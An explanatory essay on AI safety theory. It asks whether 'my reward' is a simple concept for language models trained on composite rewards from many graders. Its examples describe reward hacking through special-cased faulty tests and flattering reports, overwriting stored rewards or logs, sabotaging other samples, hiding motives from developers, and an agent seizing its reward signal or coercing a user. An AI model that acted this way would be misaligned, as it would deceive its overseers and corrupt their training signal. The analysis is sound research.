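# How simple is the concept of "my reward" when reward comes from many graders?

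## Reward, reward-seeking and the argument from simplicity

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and it plays a large part in turning the model into an assistant or a software agent. Some researchers worry that a model given enough of this training will come to pursue the reward itself instead of what its developers meant the reward to encourage. One of their reasons is that "get reward" looks like a simple goal, and training seems to favour simple goals. Whether the goal is simple depends on what reward is and how a model could form a concept of it.

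### One round of training

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list of names, and the model writes eight answers. It builds each answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. A grader then scores the answers. A grader can be anything that scores a model's output, such as a test suite, a rubric that another model applies, a person, or a reward model, which is a network that imitates people's ratings. Here, a test suite gives a 1 to the three answers that pass and a 0 to the five that fail. The training software records these scores and uses them to compute a small change to the weights.

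In the simplest methods, which go by the name of policy gradient, the change that one answer contributes is

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, θ the weights, and πθ(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that answer. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more likely, and α sets the size of the step. R is the reward and b is a baseline, often the average reward of all the answers to the same prompt. In the example the average is 0.375, so each passing answer has a factor of +0.625 and pulls the weights towards itself, while each failing answer has a factor of −0.375 and pushes them away. Then the next prompt comes, and so on over many thousands of rounds.

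In that formula, R multiplies a direction of change. It is not part of the prompt or the answer, and the model has finished writing before the number exists. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes how the process would look from the inside if the model were conscious. It would wake with no memories, act, fall unconscious, and wake again with no memories and a slightly altered mind. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the others. Eventually there will be dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit for sitting. The familiar picture of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits is therefore misleading.

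A model sometimes sees evidence about a grader. An agent working on a coding task may run some tests itself and read the results, and a prompt may describe how someone will mark the answer. But the model normally doesn't see the stored reward, the number that the training software records and uses for the update.

So a model that pursues reward must get its concept of reward from somewhere else. One source is pretraining text, which includes textbooks on reinforcement learning and many discussions of AI systems that cheat on their tests. Another is regularities in the training tasks. If hidden tests determine the reward on thousands of coding problems, a model that guesses what a checker would look for will tend to do better than one that doesn't, and the updates will strengthen the guessing even though the checker never appears in any prompt. The two sources may produce different concepts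 of reward.

### What counts as a reward-seeker

A reward-seeker is a model that represents how graders score it and chooses actions because it expects them to score well. The idea comes mostly from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training only to gain power later. Carlsmith describes "reward-on-the-episode seekers", models that understand their training and intrinsically value doing well according to some part of the reward process. An episode is roughly the stretch of activity over which training pushes the model to do well, such as a single coding problem. The definition is limited to the episode because training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about reward in other episodes, so a model that wanted reward for all time would be a different and more ambitious kind of model.

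Carlsmith distinguishes these models from ones that pursue whatever the reward process rewards. Suppose one engineer at a widget company wants to design good widgets and another wants a good performance review. Their work looks the same while the reviews are accurate, and differs only when a bad widget would get a good review.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses a somewhat wider definition. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This includes wanting a good score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The definition also allows for a model that seeks reward in agentic coding work but not in ordinary chat.

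On either definition, a model that gets high reward is not necessarily a reward-seeker. For example, it may have learned to write the expected test outputs straight into its code. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. But if the model does it out of habit, without any thought of a grader, it is not a reward-seeker.

### Why training on reward need not produce a goal about reward

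Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily seek reward, even though the training process maximises reward.

Turner's first argument is about how reward changes an agent. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot drops litter in a bin, each update strengthens the computations running at the time, which are about litter, bins and how to move the robot's arm. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but no thought about the button has ever been strengthened, so the robot has no particular reason to press it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which does remove much of the intuition that an agent would seek reward.

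The second argument is about selection. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly do not care about it, so selecting for X does not by itself establish that the result wants X. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the process selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Ringer gives a real example from the video game CoinRun, where researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right.

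These arguments seem sufficient against the claim that reward-seeking is automatic, but they are weaker as reasons to think it unlikely in today's language models. People can care a great deal about the opinion of someone whose verdict they will never hear, so Ringer is too quick to say that a learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward" because the model never sees the reward. Turner's robot has to discover the button after its other motives have formed, whereas a language model has read about reward before its first round of reinforcement learning. Turner notes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way the essay does not analyse.

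Task variety also matters. Redness and reward go together in one maze but not in a thousand different environments, and whenever they diverge, the update disfavors a model that follows redness. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, an appendix to the "AI 2027" scenario, makes this the main argument for expecting reward-seeking: if a capable model is trying to do anything other than get reinforced, it will sometimes score lower in training than it could have, and training will correct it. Kokotajlo also lists counterarguments: such occasions may be rare, the number of training steps is finite, and some easier target might track reward perfectly throughout training. Turner had already conceded that with a broad curriculum, such as one with both mazes and sonnets, thoughts about reward may gain strength from every task, while each task-specific skill gains it only from its own.

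Part of the disagreement arises because people are predicting different things. Turner is concerned with a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A model that writes code to satisfy a checker, but doesn't aim for the reward value in the training software, could count as a reward-seeker under Højmark and colleagues' definition without being a reward optimizer under Turner's.

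### The argument from simplicity

If training does not settle the matter by definition, something has to explain why it would land on reward and not on one of reward's many companions. Simplicity is the usual candidate. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Among the goals that would earn high reward, training favours those that are cheap to specify and that work in every training environment.
2. "Get reward" is cheap to specify.
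3. "Get reward" works in every training environment.
4. Therefore training favours "get reward" over goals that cost more to specify or that work only in some environments.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a similar formulation, describing reward-seeking as a simple goal that generalises well across training and requires only reasoning that training calls for. That last feature is meant to give reward-seekers an advantage over schemers, models that seek reward only as a step towards power, because a schemer also needs a way to decide when to stop seeking reward.

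Premise 1 joins two claims that have different support. The case for generality is that a motive which applies everywhere gets strengthened everywhere. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, add that when a model has no ready habit for a new environment but can work out what would score well, the update strengthens whatever made it act on that knowledge. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* (2026) gives the same result. Under its assumptions, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however unlikely it was at the start. The case for simplicity is more indirect. Carlsmith's preferred version is that an algorithm which uses fewer of the network's parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which should raise reward. There is also some evidence that randomly initialised networks are biased towards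 simple functions before training, though Carlsmith had not looked into it closely.

The argument from simplicity concerns only what training favours, other things being equal, and other pressures can outweigh that preference. Redwood Research points out that the same reasoning supports not just reward-seekers but a whole family of fitness-seekers, models that pursue being selected by training or something causally close to that, such as being the version that the developers deploy. There is little agreement on how much weight the argument deserves. When asked whether a goal of reward or reinforcement would feature prominently in an imagined AI system of 2027, Kokotajlo put the chance at 50%, and two others filling in the same table put it at 5% and 20%.

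### What "cheap to specify" means

The standard way to make simplicity precise is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. If a string of 1,000 binary digits is "01" repeated 500 times, a very short program will print it. If the string came from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself, and its description length is about 1,000 bits. Now suppose that a sender and receiver both have a numbered catalogue of 1,024 strings that includes the coin-toss string. The sender can specify it by its number, which takes only ten bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The string is as irregular as before, but its description is shorter because the language now contains a name for it.

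Both parts of the example apply to goals. Description length is relative to a language, and nobody knows quite what language a neural network's goals are written in. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in ordinary code from the number of parameters the network uses for that algorithm, and complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which measure they use. The catalogue corresponds to what the model already knows. A capable language model has to understand honesty, gold coins and reward whatever goal it pursues. The extra description a goal needs is then mainly a pointer, a short specification that picks out a concept the model already has. Carlsmith suspects that, measured this way, the differences in simplicity between goals are very small.

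However, a pointer needs something to point at, which is a difficulty for premise 2. In the sorting example, reward was one number from one test suite, so it hardly mattered whether "reward" meant the number, passing the tests or satisfying whoever wrote them. Current training is rarely that simple. Even the deliberately simplified coding agent in Mallen and Shlegeris has a reward that adds the number of tests passed to a reward model's score. A composite reward, which is calculated from several graders and penalties or from different graders on different tasks, can be much more complicated.

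The argument also works only if "reward" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. "The tests pass" may be very simple for a model to specify, but it is useless as a goal when the task is to write a condolence letter. "Whatever number the training software stores" applies to every task, but a model that has never seen the number may not have a ready-made concept of it and may have to assemble a description instead. If the simple concept and the universal concept are different, the argument equivocates and the conclusion does not follow. For a model with many graders, could "my reward" refer to any single thing that is both simple to specify and applicable to every task?

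## How a training reward is assembled from several graders

The number that the training software stores for an answer usually comes at the end of a small calculation. In a general form it is

R(x, y) = w₁g₁(x, y) + w₂g₂(x, y) + … − p(y) − βk(x, y)

with x and y again standing for the prompt and the answer. Each g is one grader's verdict, usually a number between 0 and 1, and each w is the weight that the developers give to that grader. The term p is a penalty for such things as excessive length or bad formatting. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from an earlier version of itself, and β sets its strength. Few training runs use every term, and most weights are zero on any given task, because a proof and a poem need different graders.

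### Automatic verifiers

An automatic verifier is a program that checks an answer against a fixed standard. On a math problem, it compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. On a coding problem, it runs the model's program on a set of test cases. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI tried using the share of tests passed as the reward, and also tried giving a reward of 1 only when every test passes. A program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9 under the first scheme and 0 under the second.

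Verifiers can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. A test suite, for example, can miss a bug, or fail a correct program because one of the tests is wrong. Models often write the tests. For some of Olmo 3's coding problems, the developers had a model write a solution and a set of test cases, and ran the solution on them. They kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that it failed. This removes many bad tests, but not those that share a mistake with the solution.

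The distinction between verifiers and other graders is also less sharp than the name "verifier" suggests. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a specialist model whose mathematics and science rewards come from another language model that judges whether the answer is right. Only its coding rewards come from running tests.

### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "gives the refund deadline" or "does not recommend a competitor". Given the answer and the rubric, a grading model marks each criterion as met or not. Software then turns the marks into a number, which in the simplest case is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

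The way of turning marks into a number can matter as much as the criteria. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained copies of an NVIDIA model separately on five sets of tasks, and for two of these sets they used

(c + 0.5a) / 1.5

where c is the share of criteria met and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine criteria out of ten gets 0.60, and one that meets all ten gets 1. The last criterion is therefore worth 0.40, while each of the others is worth about 0.07.

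For tasks set inside a simulated company, Mehta and Chen used rubrics that also list things the model must not change, and breaking one of these prohibitions reduces the reward to zero or below. The prohibitions seem to have reduced rule-breaking on AutomationBench, a separate test of office work, where the copy of the model trained with them broke at least one rule in 32.5% of tasks, down from 37.3% before training. A copy trained only to answer questions about documents also became better at completing the office tasks, but its rate of rule-breaking rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. The two sets of training tasks differ in many other ways, so the prohibitions may not be the whole explanation.

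A rubric's criteria can be wrong. Mehta and Chen had AI systems audit the rubrics of a document-reading benchmark that their own company had built, and the systems judged 49 criteria to be broken. Models now write many rubrics, and *RubricArmor* (2026) found that these can leave out something essential or describe it incompletely, so that a poor answer earns full reward.

The grading model is a separate source of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats its score as a sum:

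score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes favoring long answers, flattery, and answers containing claims that they have met the criteria. Mehta and Chen tried to guard against such claims by instructing the grading model not to treat an answer's claims about itself as evidence.

Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that graders with the rubric preferred the model after training, while graders without it preferred the model from before. Using a stronger grader in training did not remove the disagreement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that the rubric score diverged from a measure of quality not used in training. These results could all be correct. Noise unrelated to what the model writes should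 mostly average out over thousands of answers, but if the model can trigger a grader's bias, on purpose or by habit, the updates can strengthen the behavior that triggers it.

The remedy in *Rubric Dropout* is to delete some of the rubric's criteria at random each time a prompt comes up. All the answers to the prompt are graded on the same shortened rubric, but the rubric may be different the next time, so even a single grader's verdict on a single prompt has no fixed definition.

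### Human ratings and reward models

A human rater typically reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one. Chatbot users give a cruder rating when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People can be swayed by an answer's confidence, length and agreement with their own opinions, and they can miss errors that take expertise or time to find.

They are also far too slow to grade a training run. The main stage described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scored 4,096 answers at every step. Developers therefore collect a stock of human choices and train a reward model to imitate them. The traditional kind, a Bradley–Terry model, takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score r, and its training fits the scores to the rule

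probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%, and a lead of one point raises it to about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The reward model reproduces the raters' mistakes and adds its own, especially on answers unlike any that the raters saw.

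Many developers have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that write their judgments as text. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), these generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with rubrics and a generative grader that needs only a small set of human annotations (*DeepSeek V4*, 2026). The same network writes the answers and grades them, and DeepSeek trained it to do both together. The model's own concept of a good answer may therefore be very close to the grader's.

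### Penalties for length and format

Some terms in the reward measure features that have little to do with an answer's content, such as its length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the length penalty is zero up to 4,096 tokens and then rises linearly to 0.5 at the 8,192-token limit, whether or not the answer is correct.

*WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trained teams of AI agents to gather information from the web, shows how several such terms fit together. Its reward is

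R = answer + format + tool − length

if the format is valid, and 0 if it isn't. The answer term measures how well the items the agents found match the correct list. The format term checks the layout, and the tool term checks whether the agents opened a browser at least once. Developers add terms like these because they usually go along with good work. They err whenever the two come apart: a pointless visit to a web page satisfies the tool term, and an excellent list in an invalid layout earns nothing at all.

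### The KL penalty

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here the distributions belong to the model in training and to a fixed reference model, normally the same model as it was before reinforcement learning. For one answer, the software can calculate

k(x, y) = log πθ(y | x) − log πref(y | x)

and the average of k over the model's answers is the KL divergence. If k is 4, the model is now e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to write that answer as the reference model is.

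*Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that it limits over-optimisation of the reward and preserves desirable features of the reference model. A model that has found a strange way to get a high score from a flawed grader has probably moved a long way from where it started. But the penalty applies equally to good changes, so it is as large for a brilliant solution that the reference model would hardly ever have written as for an equally unlikely piece of flattery.

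Many recent runs leave out the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* dropped it to allow freer updates, and reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Mehta and Chen also left it out, and the two main rubric-trained runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had it neither in the reward nor in the separate part of the training objective where developers sometimes put it. Other work keeps it, including *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trained a model to judge whether coding agents had succeeded. Olmo 3's result may not hold for every run, because mechanical checks cover about four fifths of its training prompts and probably leave less room for over-optimisation than a learned grader does.

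### Adding scores and assigning tasks

Developers combine graders partly by arithmetic. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a feature, which the company is now withdrawing, that lets customers nest graders inside one another. Each grader returns a number from 0 to 1, and a "multigrader" applies a formula to their results to produce a single score. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that write research reports, adds a rubric score to rewards for format, citations and use of search tools, giving the rubric the largest weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts verifiable criteria and criteria that need a model's judgment into the same rubric, and reduces them to one number.

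The other method is to assign different tasks to different graders. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a stage that sends the answers from each training environment to that environment's own verifier or reward model. An environment is a set of tasks and the software for running and scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Super* used 21 environments and 37 datasets, covering areas including mathematics, code, safety, chat and puzzles. One environment rewards the model for not refusing harmless requests, and another for resisting attempts to trick it into complying with harmful ones. For the 1 to 2% of prompts that ask for low effort, the reward also depends on how few tokens the model uses. The developers trained on all the environments at once because training on a single one made the model much worse at other things.

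A single training run can use both methods, with one formula for a coding task and another for a conversation. "The reward" is then a set of formulas and a rule for choosing among them.

The released model may not be the one trained with the graders. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make more than ten specialists, each with its own prompts and reward signals. It then trained a single final model to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on text that the final model had written, a method called on-policy distillation. This stage doesn't use graders' verdicts, and it replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage in DeepSeek's earlier process. Nemotron 3.5 Super's training also ends with distillation from several specialists. Outsiders can't always reconstruct such arrangements, because companies often document their use of rubrics only in part, according to *A Survey on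 Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer trains a coding model with the reward

R = tests + 0.5 × rubric + 0.5 × reward model − 0.05 × KL

and that the model writes three answers to one prompt. The numbers here are invented. One of the ten tests is faulty and expects a wrong result. Answer A is an honest program with a plain report, and it fails the faulty test. Answer B contains a special case that recognises the faulty test and returns the wrong result that it expects. Answer C fails the faulty test like A, but comes with a report that flatters the user and makes the work sound better than it is.

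| Answer | Tests | Rubric | Reward model | KL | R | R if tests count four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.40 | 4.10 |
| B: special case | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.35 | 4.35 |
| C: flattering report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.55 | 4.25 |

With the original weights, C gets the highest reward because its flattery raises two graders' scores by more than the drift penalty takes away. If the developer notices the flattery and raises the weight on the tests from 1 to 4, B gets the highest reward. The graders' scores for each answer haven't changed, but the updates now favour cheating on a test instead of flattering the user.

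Changing the weight on the tests can't make A, the honest answer, win, because A and C have the same test score and C stays 0.15 ahead. Raising β above 0.2 puts A first, but only because A is the closest of the three to what the reference model would have written. If the reference model had tended to produce flattering answers, raising β could have helped C.

Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

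### Why the optimum is not the highest score

The tests, the rubric and the reward model all score the answer, while the KL term compares two models' probabilities of writing it. The same text can therefore have a KL of 4 today and 7 next week, after the weights have changed. The KL term also changes the training objective.

Let G be the reward before the software subtracts the KL penalty: 1.60 for A, 1.65 for B and 1.80 for C. Training with the penalty tries to find the probabilities π that maximise

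average G − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

Without the second term, the solution would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. To find the solution with it, consider moving a little probability onto an answer y. The objective changes at the rate

G(x, y) − β(log(π(y | x) / πref(y | x)) + 1)

At the optimum this rate must be the same for all answers, since otherwise it would pay to move probability from one to another. Rearranging gives

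π*(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) × exp(G(x, y) / β)

The best model under this objective reweights the reference model's probabilities in favour of answers that score well. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form of the result to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics.

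In the example β is 0.05, so the tilt favours C over A by a factor of exp(0.20 / 0.05), or about 55. If the reference model writes A 1,000 times as often as C, the optimal model still writes A about 18 times as often as C, even though C scores higher. A smaller β makes the tilt steeper, and as β approaches zero, the optimal model writes the top-scoring answer almost every time.

The formula also implies that, at the optimum, G minus the KL penalty is the same for every answer the model could give to that prompt. The values of R in the table differ, so the model has not reached its optimum. Further updates would make C more common until its growing KL penalty eliminated its lead in R. A model that somehow pursued R itself, penalty included, would then have no reason to prefer one answer over another.

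### Scoring against the other samples

The baseline b in the update formula is the other part of the calculation that is not a verdict on the answer. *Olmo 3* and Mehta and Chen both set b to the average reward across the group of answers to the same prompt, which many current methods also do, following Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). R − b is usually called the answer's advantage.

With the original weights, the average of the three rewards is 1.433. The advantages are about −0.03 for A, −0.08 for B and +0.12 for C, so the update makes the honest answer less likely. If the model had written only A and B, the average would have been 1.375 and A would have had an advantage of +0.025. The text of A, the graders and the stored reward of 1.40 are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether the model also wrote a more flattering answer. When all the answers in a group earn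 the same reward, every advantage is zero and both teams discard the group, so the model learns nothing from it even if every answer is perfect.

Subtracting the group's average reward can turn a positive reward into a penalty. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a reward that gave 1 to correct answers no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 to longer correct ones, and 0 to wrong ones. If all eight answers in a group are correct and four of them are long, the average is 0.75. Each long answer then has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of −0.25, so training pushes the model away from it even though it is correct. In one run, this penalized every correct derivation longer than 1,240 tokens, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell back to 34.34%.

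The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the example, this turns −0.03, −0.08 and +0.12 into roughly −0.39, −0.98 and +1.37. A group whose rewards differ by hundredths then changes the weights about as much as one whose rewards differ by whole points. When different tasks have different graders, the division therefore removes any difference in scale between the graders. *Olmo 3* left the division out because it gives extra influence to questions that are much too easy or much too hard.

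### What the updates leave undetermined

Subtracting the group's average removes information about how high the rewards are overall. If the software added 10 to the reward of every answer to the coding prompt, the three rewards would become 11.40, 11.35 and 11.55, but the advantages would not change.

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, proves a more general result about what a change in behaviour can reveal about the reward behind it. In a simplified form that ignores anything that happens after the answer, a model that has reached the KL-regularised optimum satisfies

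log(π*(y | x) / πref(y | x)) = (G(x, y) − V(x)) / β

where V(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Now add any amount c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x. V(x) rises by the same amount, the two additions cancel, and the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. The amount can be different for every prompt. From the behaviour before and after training, one can recover how much better one answer scored than another answer to the same prompt, but not how high either of them scored.

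Ortega's full argument requires the strong assumption that the update is exactly a Bayesian update within one fixed probabilistic model. This isn't true of KL-regularised training in general, let alone of a run that stops early or has no KL term. The ambiguity about levels remains without this assumption, because it follows directly from the formula for the optimum. Subtracting the group's average also produces it, even without a KL penalty.

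Training a model with many graders may therefore never establish a common scale across tasks. Suppose a condolence letter earns 0.6 from a reward model and a program earns 1.40 from the composite reward above. The updates don't depend on which score is higher, because the software compares letters with letters and programs with programs. The spread of the scores still matters, at least when the software doesn't divide it out. Multiplying all the coding rewards by four would then make the coding updates larger. The levels would also matter if a single prompt let an agent choose between writing the letter and writing the program, because the software would compare the two in the same group.

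## What "my reward" could refer to

Between a model's work and the model that people eventually use, reward takes several forms. A concept's referent is the thing in the world that the concept is about, and any of these forms could be the referent of a model's concept of reward. In rough causal order, the candidates are:

work done → grader's verdict → rater's approval → combined score → stored reward → return on an action → weight update → influence on the deployed model

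In most rounds of training, the things "my reward" could refer to rise and fall together, so people rarely have to specify which one they mean. The order given for them is slightly idealised. For example, if a reward model imitates people's ratings, the people's approval came before the model's score.

### From the work to the stored reward

In the earlier example of a coding prompt with ten tests, one of them faulty, the work done is the program itself and whether it does what the prompt asked. A model that cares only about this is not a reward-seeker, because it needn't represent a grader, but everything later in the chain is supposed to measure the work. The grader's verdict can differ from the quality of the work because a correct program fails the faulty test and a program with a special case for that test passes it.

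The rater's approval is a person's favourable judgment, whether the person gives it directly or a reward model imitates it. The program with the special case gets full marks from the test suite, but an engineer who read the code would probably dislike it. The verdict and the rater's approval can differ even when the grader is a person, because a rater who prefers the first of two answers may click the second by mistake.

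The combined score is the result of the whole formula. When the tests count four times, the program with the special case has the highest combined score, although the reward model gives its highest score to the one with the flattering report. A model that aimed at approval, as estimated by the reward model, would therefore write the flattering report, while one that aimed at the combined score would write the special case.

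The software then stores the score, usually unchanged. But the software might crash and record a default value of 0, or an agent might find a way to overwrite the number. Overwriting it would be reward tampering, which means changing the scoring process or the stored reward, whereas reward hacking leaves the scoring process in place.

Redwood Research counts a model as a reward-seeker if it seeks the number stored as its reward or something extremely close to that number on the causal chain, such as "the score the reward-model would assign" or good performance by the training criteria. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "close" to mean that something explains much of the variation in what training selects, with few steps in between. If a reward model is the only grader, its score determines the stored number, so a model that seeks the score will normally behave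 in training just like one that seeks the number. Most reasons to expect one kind of model are then also reasons to expect the other.

This works less well for a composite reward. A model that sought only the reward model's score would write the flattering report under either weighting, and would get less total reward when the tests counted four times. "Performing well according to the training criteria" doesn't have this problem, but in a run with dozens of environments the criteria change from task to task.

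### A high number in the log

Suppose the training software writes each reward both to the variable the algorithm uses for the update and to a log file the developers read. Suppose also that a model wants the number in the log to be high. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses this case to show that training's effect on a motive can depend on how the model acts on it.

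The model could edit the log to show a 10, but the variable would still hold the 0.2 that the program earned, and the update would use that 0.2. If the average for the group is 0.6, the update makes editing the log less likely. The model could instead write a program that passes more tests. This raises the numbers in both the log and the variable, because both come from the same score, and the update strengthens whatever led the model to do it, including the wish for a high number in the log.

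Whether training favours wanting a high log entry depends on whether the model can edit the log. If it can't, wanting a high log entry and wanting a high reward lead to the same programs, and training strengthens both. If the log is easy to edit, a model that edits it instead of programming gets a low reward, so training makes that behaviour less likely. But a model that passes the tests and also edits the log gets a high reward for the whole answer, and a simple policy-gradient update then makes the edit more likely along with everything else in the answer.

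By contrast, Redwood Research expects that a model aiming for a high value in the variable would exploit any bug it found that let it overwrite the reward used in the update, even if the tests failed and the logged reward stayed low. Training would reinforce this overwriting, but not editing the log.

The general rule in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", provided that the correlation still holds when the model tries to exploit it. The correlate can be inside the model. The essay describes a "wireheader", which cares about patterns of activation in its own network that training has tied to success, much as a person might care about feeling happy. It would act like a reward-seeking model in most situations, but it would accept a machine that produced those activations without the success.

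### Reward on an episode and return on an action

Reinforcement learning often credits each action with its own return, the sum of the rewards from that action onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent takes three actions and receives rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With γ = 1, the returns are 3, 3 and 2, because the last return leaves out the reward of 1 earned earlier. With γ = 0.5, they are 1, 2 and 2.

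Language model training usually gives a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the return on every action equals the reward on the episode, so each token of the honest program with a stored reward of 1.40 has a return of 1.40. Redwood Research concludes that in this setting a model that seeks return on its current action behaves the same as one that seeks reward on the episode, and that training could produce either.

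Pursuing the final reward and pursuing the return on the current action lead to different behaviour when actions in one episode face different incentives. A method called MONA can deliberately create such differences by adding an overseer's approval of each action to the return on that action. Suppose an agent could weaken a test early in a task, which would raise the final reward by 1, but the overseer's disapproval would reduce the return on that step by 2. A model that pursues the final reward would weaken the test, while the update would favour a model that pursues the return on its current action and so leaves the test alone.

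Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not be one transcript. If a model writes some code and then answers a separately graded question about whether it cheated, the transcript contains two episodes. While answering the question, a model that cares only about reward on the current episode has no reason to protect its code's score. Several transcripts may also form a single episode if they contribute to one shared reward. Redwood Research also thinks return-seeking is somewhat less plausible if an action is a single token, because of limits on computation.

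In group-based methods such as GRPO, "my reward" could also mean doing better than the other answers to the same prompt. In the coding example, removing the flattering answer from the group changed the honest program's advantage from negative to positive without changing its stored reward. A model optimizing for advantage would therefore gain from sabotaging the other answers, if it could influence them, while a model optimizing for stored reward would not.

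### The weight update and influence on the deployed model

A higher return does not always produce a larger update. Many algorithms use clipping, which limits how much one round of training can change an action's probability, usually to around 20%. As a simplified example, suppose that any advantage above 2 has the same effect as an advantage of 2. One strategy gives an advantage of 2 every time, and another gives 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second strategy has a higher average advantage (5 rather than 2) but a smaller average effect on the weights (1 rather than 2). A model that wanted return would therefore choose the second strategy, while one that wanted to be reinforced would choose the first. Redwood Research thinks training might instead produce a model that wants return but cares little about very large amounts of it.

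The last candidate is influence on the deployed model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "influence" to mean how much a pattern of computation in the network is responsible for the model's behaviour, which one could estimate by removing the pattern and measuring how much the behaviour changes. A large update in a pattern's favour doesn't guarantee it influence after release, because later training may undo the update or the developers may discard that version of the model. When developers distil several specialist models into a final model, as DeepSeek did, a specialist's influence depends on what the final model copies from it.

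Developers could distinguish a model that wants reward from one that wants influence with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, when it understands that accepting may stop them from deploying it. A model that wants reward on the episode should accept, while one that wants influence in deployment should refuse and keep its motives hidden. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and a model may well suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does.

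### Whether the grader is fixed

Even if we know what "my reward" refers to, we still don't know what a model would be willing to do to get it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed this in the comments under *Physics of RL*, the essay with the toy model of how reward-seeking spreads. He imagined an agent whose reward is a function of its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might seize control of its reward signal and set it to infinity. It might leave the signal alone but force the user to exercise forever, under threat of death. Or it might suggest a sensible exercise routine, as its designers intended. Byrnes asked whether the essay was meant to distinguish the first outcome from the other two.

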